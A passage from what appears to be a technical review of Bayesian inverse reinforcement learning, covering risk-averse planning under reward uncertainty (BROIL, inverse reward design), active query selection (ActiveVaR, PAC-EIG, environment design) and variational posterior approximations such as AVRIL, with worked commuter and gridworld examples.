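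The method turns this objective into a linear program. Instead of a policy, it looks for occupancies u(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. A commuter who always waits under the original bus service has an occupancy of 1.82 at the stop and 0.82 at work, so her return is −1 × 1.82 + 10 × 0.82 = 6.4. Returns are linear in the occupancies, and so are the constraints that make them possible:

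Σ u(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) u(s,a)

The left-hand sum runs over the actions available in s′, the right-hand sum runs over all states and actions, and p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Every visit to a state must either begin a trajectory or follow from an earlier action.

For sampled rewards Rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, the program then maximizes

λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

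subject to zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ. The variables zᵢ measure how far each return falls short of σ. (The standard form in the paper's appendix adds the z term instead of subtracting it, which would let the objective grow without limit.) Dividing each u(s,a) by the total for its state gives the policy. A problem with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time needed to sample the rewards.

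The resulting policy may choose actions at random. With λ = 0, the delivery robot does best by taking the shortcut on 9% of trips, which raises its CVaR from 3 to 3.6. The occasional shortcut improves the return under sample 1, where the main road is worst. Under sample 10, where the shortcut is disastrous, the main road's return is high enough to offset a few shortcuts. However, CVaR here averages over the robot's own random choices, just as it does over random transitions. On any single trip, the robot still has about a 0.9% chance of going through the flower beds against the owner's wishes.

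Brown and colleagues first tested the method on a problem in which an agent can repair an aging factory machine or leave it alone. The agent had no demonstrations, only a prior under which leaving the machine alone carried a small penalty on average but could carry a very large one when the machine was old. With λ = 1 the agent never made repairs. With λ = 0 it always repaired the machine in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so earlier. Intermediate values of λ produced policies with slightly lower expected return than λ = 1 but much better CVaR.

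In a second version of BROIL, ψ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, although the baseline is the demonstrator's policy, not the optimal one. Subtracting the demonstrator's return doesn't affect which policy has the best mean, but it changes which rewards count as bad cases.

In a gridworld of red and white cells, both versions learned from one demonstration, which stayed on white. The demonstration didn't show how bad red was, or what to do in the corner it never visited. With λ = 0, the basic version took a shortcut through one red cell, because under some possible rewards white cells were penalized too, so a longer route would do worse. The baseline version avoided red completely, because it measured risk by how much worse its policy would do than the demonstrator under each possible reward.

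BROIL had better expected return and CVaR than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL, a method that plans for the worst possible reward. But Brown and colleagues measured both quantities on the same posterior samples that BROIL had used for optimization. BROIL's linear program could also choose any policy the other methods could find, so BROIL could hardly have done worse. The experiment measures the size of the difference under the posterior, but it doesn't show that BROIL does better under a demonstrator's true reward.

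### Larger problems

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, improves a policy through repeated trials:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Calculate the average return of these trajectories under every sampled reward.
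3. Find the σ that maximizes the CVaR formula.
4. Make actions more likely if they did well under the sampled rewards, giving reward i the weight pᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] if its return is at most σ and pᵢλ otherwise. Return to step 1.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, rewards in the tail count 11 times as much as equally probable rewards outside it. Step 2 takes extra computation but no extra trials.

In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey area. The area had an average bonus of 5 but a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. With a high λ, the robot drove straight through, and with a low λ, it almost always went around. Setting λ to 0 made training unstable, and the resulting policy had a lower expected return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

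Javed and colleagues also inferred posteriors from people's comparisons between recorded runs. One robot had to collect trash without entering a grey border. A robot arm had to reach a target in new layouts, some with an area in the way that no recorded run had entered. These are the averages per episode:

| Reward used for planning | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at target | Steps in unfamiliar area |
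|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Whole posterior (PG-BROIL) | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The cautious robot even collected more trash. Under the posterior mean reward, staying inside the border was worth about as much as picking up trash, so a robot optimizing that reward had little reason to collect any. Under other plausible rewards, staying inside without collecting trash was bad, and only collecting trash did well under all of them. This doesn't contradict the mean-reward theorem, which guarantees the best average over the posterior but not the best result for one particular true reward.

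λ was 0.8 for the trash robot and 0.15 for the arm. Javed and colleagues reported the λ that worked best for the trash robot, but a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify it this way. The arm's results come from only three training runs and vary widely between episodes, so the small difference in steps at the target means little.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer can also write down a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as a proxy, which is evidence about what the designer wants but not a definition of it. They assume that she picked the proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind:

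P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Bayes' rule gives a posterior over true rewards, as it does for demonstrations. The normalizing sum runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and each proxy needs its own forward planning. One approximation samples a limited number of proxies. Another plans with the actual proxy in the training environment and treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations.

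Suppose the designer expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Every proxy then has the same training return under two true rewards that differ only in how they value lava, so the posterior over lava's value equals the prior. A robot that took the proxy literally would treat lava as harmless if the proxy gave it no penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a gridworld whose training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. It largely avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the proxy reward often crossed it. In another version, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one of them classified as the target. The cautious robot preferred the real target, on which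 both sensors agreed.

They then removed the lava feature, leaving the robot with 50 raw measurements per cell. The robot still avoided lava well when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those measurements. It did less well when the proxy depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier often labeled lava as one of these before the robot could assess it.

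### The cost of caution

The Lavaland experiment counted only how often the robot entered lava, so a robot that avoided everything new would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

Suppose a new path saves the delivery robot 3 units but crosses unfamiliar ground whose reward has a uniform prior from −10 to 10. On average, the path is worth 3 more than the old route. In the worst 10% of cases, the ground is worth −9 on average, so the CVaR of the difference is −6. A robot that considers only those cases stays on the old route and may never learn that the ground is harmless. Its choice depends on the prior. If the prior ranged from −2 to 2, the CVaR would be 1.2 and the same robot would take the path.

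The right amount of caution depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that comes across an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down, but the vacuum cleaner can continue with little risk. The weight λ can express this difference, though someone has to choose it. Caution protects only against rewards the posterior includes, so it can fail if the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

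Instead of acting cautiously, an agent can ask the designer about the reward. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer of a flight-booking assistant forgets to penalize overnight flights because they never affected the choice during training. A cautious assistant might avoid all overnight flights, including bargains she would have accepted. The paper's assistant asks her to compare reward functions that treat these flights differently, then plans with the posterior mean reward.

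### What counts as zero

The zero point doesn't affect which policy has the best mean, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose the delivery robot measures each route relative to the main road. The main road then scores 0 under every sample and the shortcut scores −37 in its worst case, so the robot takes the main road. If it measures relative to the shortcut instead, the shortcut scores 0 under every sample and the main road scores −6 in its worst case, so the robot takes the shortcut. The shortcut's mean is 0.1 higher either way.

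Behaviour often leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined. In a process that never ends, subtracting 1 from the reward of every state changes no decision, but with γ = 0.95 it lowers every return by 20. A sampled reward could land in the low-return tail just because of such a constant. Subtracting the return of a common reference under the same reward from each policy's return removes the constant. The baseline version of BROIL does this with the demonstrator's return.

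Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines, including the starting state and average behaviour in training, and expected the best choice to vary between problems. Average behaviour in training worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

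A planner that guards against the worst plausible reward can pick that reward once for a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one plausible reward gives −5 for grass and 0 for sand, and another gives the reverse. A path with one step on each is worth −5 under either reward, but taking the worst case at each step gives −10, which no single reward implies. This stricter rule nevertheless avoided lava more reliably in experiments, perhaps because it doesn't need one sampled reward to contain the worst case for every terrain.

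A reference point doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. Brown and colleagues scale each sampled weight vector so that its squared weights add up to 1, while *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. A reward that depends on only one feature is the same under both rules. If a reward depends equally on ten features, each weight is about 0.32 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. Switching rules can therefore change both the mean reward and which sampled rewards make up the worst 5%.

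## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

An app that asks the commuter a question before advising her can avoid some regret, but it has to choose the question. After a thousand ordinary mornings, one more adds almost nothing, while a single morning of roadworks could show what she really thinks of walking. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses which demonstrations to request:

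1. Compute the reward posterior from the demonstrations so far.
2. Score every possible query with an acquisition function.
3. Ask for the demonstration with the highest score.
4. Add it to the data and return to step 1, until the budget runs out or the apprentice policy is good enough.

A query is usually a state. The demonstrator either picks one action there or acts for several steps from there. The acquisition functions below evaluate only the next query, because planning a whole series of queries would take too much computation.

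### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. If the commuter is equally likely to dislike or enjoy the walk, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If she then waits, the probabilities become 72% and 28%, and the entropy falls to 0.86 bits. If she walks, it falls to 0.84. The two outcomes are about equally likely, so the observer expects 0.85 bits to remain. The expected information gain (EIG) of watching her for one morning is therefore 0.15 bits.

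A morning with the reduced bus service has an expected information gain of only 0.03 bits, because both kinds of commuter would probably walk. An observer who can choose between that morning and an ordinary one should ask to see the ordinary one.

This calculation needs a new posterior for every possible answer. An equivalent formula avoids that. For a demonstration τ and an unknown reward R,

EIG = H(τ) − E[H(τ|R)]

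H(τ) is the observer's uncertainty about what the demonstrator will do. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the reward, because the demonstrator's choices are partly random. For the commuter, the difference is 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15 bits again.

### Policy entropy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active inverse reinforcement learning. Their acquisition function is the entropy of the demonstrator's action probabilities Πₛ in a state:

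α(s) = H(Πₛ|D)

The score is high when the plausible rewards imply many different action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues object that the learner may already know the best action in a state where the score is high. Their example has two states with two actions each and β = 2. In the first state, one action has a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other has a reward of 1, so the first action is always better. In the second state, each action independently has a reward of 2 with probability 10% and 3 with probability 90%, so either could be better.

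The table compares policy entropy with three other scores, which the rest of this section explains. All are in bits.

| Score | Settled state | Open state |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 1.0 | 0.860 |
| Action entropy | 0.0024 | 1.0 |
| EIG about the reward | 0.00015 | 0.085 |
| EIG about the apprentice's mistakes | 0 | 0.046 |

Policy entropy favours the settled state, where one observed action provides almost no information. It counts the plausible policies regardless of how much they differ. In the settled state, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability 99.97% or 99.9994%, depending on the policy, and telling these apart would take thousands of demonstrations.

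The example is less damaging to the method as it would be used in practice. Lopes and colleagues proposed sorting the action probabilities into buckets first, and Bajgar and colleagues used ten buckets in their experiments. With ten equal buckets, both probabilities in the settled state fall into the top one, so the score there is 0 and the learner asks about the open state. But if β is 0.25, the probabilities become 73% and 82%, which fall into different buckets, and policy entropy is again higher in the settled state, where the best action is already known.

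### Action entropy and the jail state

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) proposed an acquisition function for whole trajectories. It adds up the entropy of the demonstrator's next action along the trajectory that the learner expects from a starting state s₀:

α(s₀) = E[Σ H(a|sₜ)]

This uses the learner's uncertainty about the actions without subtracting the demonstrator's own randomness. In the open state, the action entropy is 1 bit, but only 0.085 bits of that is information about the reward. Mindermann and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own queries to reward designers, predictive entropy alone would favour questions with noisy answers.

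Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which choosing demonstrations by action entropy prevents all useful learning. One corner is a jail that the agent can never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses among them at random, and every step has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A trajectory that starts in jail stays there, so its total entropy grows with every step, and no demonstration can reduce it. The learner therefore keeps selecting the jail as the starting state and learns nothing from the demonstrations.

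When each query asks for a single action, terminal states cause the same problem, since no action there has any effect.

### ActiveVaR

Instead of measuring uncertainty, the learner can look for places where its policy might do badly. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by the value at risk of the apprentice's regret from there, usually at the 95% level:

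α(s) = VaR₀.₉₅[V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R)]

Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, uses the optimal policy for the MAP reward as the apprentice policy. It queries the state with the highest score and stops when that score falls below a threshold, which gives the user a meaningful way to decide when the robot has enough demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the threshold as a percentage of the optimal value. Whether a given regret meets the threshold then depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. For example, a regret of 1 is 5% of an optimal value of 20, but it becomes 50% if subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the optimal value to 2.

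In an example grid with coloured cells, ActiveVaR and policy entropy selected the same first query but different second ones. Policy entropy selected another state next to a blue cell, although every path from that part of the grid had to cross blue. ActiveVaR selected a state next to a yellow cell, where the answer could change the policy.

In 8 × 8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than choosing queries by policy entropy or at random. In a world with a barrier, random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret below 0.01.

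ActiveVaR can also show the demonstrator a trajectory, and the demonstrator marks which parts are good or bad. ARC, a method based on information gain, learned more from each critique but took 866 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

ActiveVaR can pick the wrong state when the potential loss comes from a later decision. Bajgar and colleagues describe a task with an early choice between rewards of 2 and −2, followed by a late choice between 10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which action brings which reward. With γ = 0.9, it could lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the early state but only 20 from the late one, so ActiveVaR selects the early state. If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5. Seeing the early choice demonstrated reduces this to 9.5, while seeing the late choice reduces it to 1. The problem disappears if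 the demonstrator continues to the end, because a trajectory from the early state reveals both choices.

### Information about the reward

Reward-EIG, which Bajgar and colleagues propose for learners who want to know the reward itself, is the expected information gain from a whole trajectory:

α(s₀) = E[log p(τ|R,s₀) − log p(τ|s₀,D)]

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expected information gain from a demonstration by simulation. They draw rewards from the posterior and simulate a Boltzmann demonstrator's trajectories under each one. They compare each trajectory's probability under its own reward with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. The transition probabilities cancel, and the sampler has usually already computed the Q-values, so the estimate needs no further inference. With N sampled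 rewards, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits, because the average always includes the trajectory's own reward.

Many simulated trajectories start from plainly uninformative states, so a second algorithm directs more of the simulations to promising states. It needed about half as many trajectories to do as well as equal allocation.

The same experiments compared whole trajectories with single actions. A trajectory, which averaged 8.8 steps, provided more information than one action but generally less than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. The better choice depends on how much of the demonstrator's time each takes. Bajgar and colleagues argue that driving in a simulator for a while may be more natural than labelling many unrelated snapshots.

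### Information about the apprentice's mistakes

An apprentice that knows to avoid lava doesn't need to know how bad lava is. PAC-EIG, the main proposal in the 2025 paper on apprenticeship learning, is therefore meant to find a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that the policy's regret is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior.

Choosing demonstrations for the information they give about total regret can miss useful ones. Suppose the apprentice takes an action worth 0. One of two alternatives is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is certainly 50, so a demonstration would give no information about it, but it could still show the apprentice how to gain 50.

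PAC-EIG instead considers each alternative action separately and measures its immediate regret:

R*(s,a) = max{0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π(s))}

In the example, the immediate regret is 50 relative to one alternative and 0 relative to the other, and a demonstration helps identify them. PAC-EIG sorts each immediate regret into three categories: zero, positive but less than (1 − γ)ε, or at least (1 − γ)ε. Its acquisition function, in the last row of the earlier table, is the expected information gain about these categories.

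The factor 1 − γ accounts for repeated mistakes. The discounts over infinitely many steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so losing less than (1 − γ)ε at every step keeps the total discounted loss below ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01.

PAC-EIG gives a mistake in a rarely visited state the same weight as one in a state the apprentice visits often. A weighted version multiplies each immediate regret by the expected discounted number of times the apprentice visits the state.

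### Comparisons in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues ran these acquisition functions in three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random seeds for each. The jail gridworld had only three unknown rewards, and each query returned a whole trajectory. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs, while action entropy selected only queries about the jail.

One experiment used a 10 × 10 gridworld with a separate unknown reward in every cell but only two possible starting states. The learner requested a single action with each query. With the weighted version of PAC-EIG, the true regret reached zero by query 50, and the policy met the PAC criterion with ε = δ = 0.1. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and unweighted PAC-EIG all had higher regret, so the improvement came from concentrating on states the apprentice would visit.

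In an 8 × 8 gridworld where the agent could start anywhere, this advantage disappeared. Reward-EIG, the regret-based scores, and ActiveVaR all did about equally well. Action entropy improved little after about 50 queries because it kept choosing states with several similarly good actions.

The choice of acquisition function therefore matters most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task. When every state is relevant, a simple risk score can do as well as an information-theoretic one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) similarly reports that, on random decision processes, every active method learned faster than passive learning with random queries.

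These comparisons favour methods that rely on the posterior, because the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed Boltzmann model and the learner knew β. Recomputing the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per query. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a faster variational approximation but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries.

### What the PAC theorems guarantee

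Two theorems show that PAC-EIG can't get stuck as action entropy does. Let n be the number of states and k the number of actions. If no policy meets the PAC criterion yet, then in at least one state a demonstrated action has an expected information gain of at least

g = δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4k²(k−1)³n)

The proof starts by supposing that the apprentice's regret is at least ε with probability greater than δ. Whenever the regret is that large, the apprentice must be making a mistake of at least (1 − γ)ε in some state, so at least one of the n states has at least a δ/n chance of such a mistake. The apprentice's action in that state also has at least a 1/k chance of being optimal, because during learning the apprentice always takes whichever of the k actions is most likely to be optimal. A Boltzmann demonstrator would behave differently depending on whether that action is optimal or a mistake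 of this size, so observing her there provides information.

The other theorem uses the fact that the initial uncertainty is finite. Each state has k(k − 1) pairs of an apprentice action and an alternative, and each pair belongs to one of three categories. The expected number of queries before the policy meets the criterion is therefore at most

log(3) nk(k−1) / g

With 64 states, four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 2.4 trillion queries. The theorem guarantees that learning will end, but not that it will be efficient. For the 10 × 10 gridworld, with five actions and β = 4, the bound is about 9 trillion, but the weighted score met the criterion within 50 queries.

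The bound is so large partly because it allows for mistakes that are very hard to detect. With β = 2, the demonstrator may prefer the better action by odds of only 1.02 to 1. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound, and halving δ doubles it. But the bound is loose even for a perfect demonstrator. For the same 64 states and four actions, it is then about 930 million queries, although seeing one action in each state would be enough.

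The proofs cover the unweighted score. The weighted version keeps the 0.01 threshold for each state's contribution to the regret, so in a world of 100 states, contributions just below the threshold could add up to almost 1, ten times the allowed ε.

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) describe their result as the first guarantee of this kind for imperfect demonstrators. Melo and Lopes (*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2013) had already adapted binary search to choosing demonstrations, but Bajgar and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

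### Changing the environment

Demonstrations in the original environment can't answer some questions about the reward, whichever state the learner asks about. For example, demonstrations from ordinary mornings can't distinguish the commuter with rewards of −1 for setting off and −2 on the road from the one with rewards of −5.5 and 3.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the demonstrator acts. For each set of transition probabilities T, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under the posterior. They then choose the environment in which even this policy has the highest expected regret:

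max over T of min over π of E[V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)]

Suppose the observer considers the commuter with rewards of −1 and −2 three times as probable as the other. On ordinary mornings both should wait, so the best policy has no regret. During the roadworks, waiting is still the best policy on average, but it has an expected regret of 0.67 because the commuter who enjoys the road should walk. The method therefore asks for a demonstration during the roadworks. With β = 1, one such morning provides an expected information gain of 0.55 bits, out of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which commuter she is.

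This criterion also avoids impossible tasks, because if no policy can reach the goal, all policies do about equally badly and the regret is close to zero. If the highest regret is zero, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every available environment.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two trajectories in each of three mazes. It found all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator went only to the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes were sometimes impossible to solve, and demonstrations in them also did not reveal all the goals.

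For larger problems, they replaced the posterior with a set of separate point estimates, one for each environment. They tested this approximation in a continuous maze and on simulated robots that hop, run or swim. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average return in new environments, on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the demonstrator:

| Where the demonstrator acted | Maze | Hopping | Running | Swimming |
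|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Choosing the environments carefully did better than picking them at random in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two, with standard errors as large as 13 points. For the hopping and running robots, the benefit came from using several environments, not from choosing them carefully. For the swimming robot, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, well above all three.

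### Exploring to reach a question

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn where its actions lead, and it may have to reach a state before it can ask about it. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study this problem in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an algorithm called AceIRL. The demonstrator recommends an action at each state the learner visits.

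AceIRL uses confidence intervals for the reward and has no prior, so it isn't Bayesian. The width of each interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√m after m observations of an action in a state. Before each round, AceIRL plans a data-collection policy that aims to reduce uncertainty about behaviour that could still be optimal and ignores states that matter only to clearly bad policies.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to

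H⁵R_max²SA / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max the largest possible reward, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. They derive the same bound for a learner that samples evenly and can observe any state at will, so in the worst case, having to travel doesn't worsen the guarantee.

In an environment with four paths that had different chances of success, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed level of regret, while random exploration needed 17,800. A simpler version that targeted the most uncertain states needed 24,200, because it didn't account for how its uncertainty would shrink during a round. On small random decision processes and a gridworld, all three needed similar numbers of samples. The simulated demonstrator never made mistakes, so these results don't show how AceIRL would perform with a Boltzmann demonstrator.

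### Choosing between reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues' flight-booking assistant asks its designer to choose between proxy rewards. It uses the same formula for expected information gain, with the designer's choice in place of the trajectory.

Several queries about small sets of proxies can reveal more than one query about a large set. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of five proxies, her answer provides at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Comparing the five in pairs could reveal their complete order, which provides up to 6.9 bits because there are 120 possible orders. The extra information concerns options that aren't the best in training but may become relevant later, such as overnight flights.

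Finding the best set would mean scoring every combination of proxies, so the assistant starts with one proxy and repeatedly adds whichever one most increases the expected information gain. In simulations, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. In another type of query, the designer adjusts only a few of the reward's weights while the rest stay fixed.

A posterior can have low entropy and still be concentrated on the wrong reward. In one experiment, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the learner modeled it as a weighted sum of the features. Its posterior had low entropy, yet its policies had high regret in new environments.

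### Evidence from people

Bajgar and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues, and Mindermann and colleagues all simulated the people who answered the queries. Brown and colleagues used human demonstrations in a driving simulator, but they provided these themselves with a keyboard. As they added demonstrations, ActiveVaR's queries moved towards rare situations that the earlier driving hadn't covered. The test had no known true reward and no comparison with random queries, so it shows that the queries were sensible but not that they saved effort. In another experiment, they used synthetic demonstrations to teach a robot where to place a vase or a spoon on a table, and used the physical robot only to test the resulting rewards.

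These experiments therefore don't show how much time active learning would save ordinary demonstrators. People may also be less reliable in the rare situations that an active learner tends to ask about. If the learner uses the same β there as for familiar situations, it will put too much weight on their answers.

The form of the question could also affect how easily and accurately people answer. Brown and colleagues expect people to find it easier to criticize a trajectory than to choose an action out of context. Mindermann and colleagues expect designers to choose more accurately from a few reward functions than from many. Their simulations assumed that the designer was equally reliable for queries of every size, an assumption they call unrealistic, and they left tests with real designers to future work.

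## Variational and neural approximations to the posterior

An active learner has to recompute the posterior after every answer, and a sampler such as ValueWalk can take hours to do this. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The user chooses a tractable family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, and an optimizer searches for the member closest to the posterior.

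### Fitting a distribution

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximation q and a target distribution p, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(R) log[q(R) / p(R)]

with an integral in place of the sum if rewards vary continuously. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from the posterior is hard to compute because it contains the normalizing constant p(D). But Bayes' rule can be rearranged to give

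log p(D) = {E[log p(D|R)] − KL(q‖prior)} + KL(q‖posterior)

where the average E is over rewards drawn from q. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the part in braces lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The part in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high if q favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and its second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

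Take the two commuters, one who dislikes walking and one who enjoys it, after a single morning of waiting:

| Probability of dislike under q | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the prior) | −0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 72% (the posterior) | −0.56 | 0.10 | −0.66 |
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.69 | −0.99 |

The ELBO reaches its maximum, log p(D), when q is the exact posterior. With many rewards, the chosen family of distributions rarely contains the exact posterior. The best approximation is then often too narrow, because the divergence heavily penalizes q for covering rewards with almost no posterior probability but only mildly for missing plausible ones.

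After a thousand ordinary mornings, for example, the posterior over the commuter's rewards for setting off and for being on the road is concentrated along a thin diagonal ridge. With normal priors of standard deviation 2, the reward for being on the road has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.5. The closest pair of independent normal distributions gives it a standard deviation of only 0.08, because a wider pair would put most of its probability off the ridge.

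*CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) proposed an early variational method, in which the reward is a hidden variable that helps a neural network predict the next state from the current state and action. Kusari reports that the method recovered the rewards of a 10 × 10 objectworld better than three other methods. However, its likelihood models the state the demonstrator reaches rather than the action she chooses, so the inferred reward would be affected by events that are unrelated to her preferences, such as whether a commuter's bus comes.

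### AVRIL's two networks

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from medical records, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and can't experiment on patients. Optimizing the ELBO directly would mean drawing rewards from q, planning for each one, and working out how the resulting Q-values change with the reward. Their method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), avoids this by training two neural networks together:

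1. The reward encoder takes a state, and optionally an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward.
2. The Q-network outputs one Q-value for each action. A softmax turns these into the probability of the demonstrated action.
3. The Q-values of successive steps imply a reward, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the demonstrator's next action.
4. An optimizer adjusts both networks to increase the sum over all demonstrated steps of

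log P(a|s) − KL(q(R)‖p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term alone would train an ordinary classifier to copy the demonstrator. The second keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior, a standard normal. The third is a soft version of the Bellman equation. It is high when the implied reward is probable under the encoder's distribution, and λ sets its weight.

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on Cartpole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander with 1 to 15 demonstrations. It matched the demonstrator's performance on all three, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than methods built only for imitation. They also used MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records, to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL was the most accurate of the methods compared, both on the ventilator decision alone and on the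 two decisions together. A second policy, trained only on the inferred reward, did almost as well.

The inferred rewards were medically plausible. The reward for ventilating an otherwise healthy patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, and blood pressure had the largest weight in a linear version of the model. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so these results can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty is right. In a small gridworld, the standard deviation was large where the demonstrator seldom went, as it should be, but this doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

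### Why one Q-function is not enough

Every reward function has its own optimal Q-values, so uncertainty about the reward implies uncertainty about the Q-values. After three mornings of waiting, the 90% credible interval for the commuter's road reward runs from −4.9 to −0.8, which puts the Q-value of walking between 2.7 and 6.4. AVRIL uses a single value for this Q-value. If that value is 5.3, the implied road reward is −2, and the soft constraint pulls the encoder's distribution towards −2.

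Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that no single Q-function can reflect the whole distribution and call the step "theoretically suspect". *X-KD* (2026), a paper about training language models, adds that AVRIL's likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so the λ term is the only link between the two.

Under the published formula, the width of the distribution then depends on λ, which the user chooses, and not on the amount of evidence. If the implied reward equals the encoder's mean, the sum of the second and third terms is highest at a variance of 1 − λ. The standard deviation is therefore 0.71 for λ = 0.5 and 0.1 for λ = 0.99, and it shrinks towards zero for λ above 1. Both terms appear once per demonstrated step, so a hundred identical steps give the same standard deviation as one.

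Bajgar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a 3 × 3 gridworld, using a version of AVRIL they had adapted to known transition probabilities. The adaptation changes the value of λ at which the distribution collapses. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. With λ = 0.2, five of the nine rewards had standard deviations below 0.2, when the correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, eight of the nine standard deviations were below 0.001.

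Researchers have also applied AVRIL's objective to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on it to align models with human preferences, and *X-KD* applies it to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. A reward distribution tied to a single Q-network has the same weakness in language models as in a gridworld.

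### QVIRL

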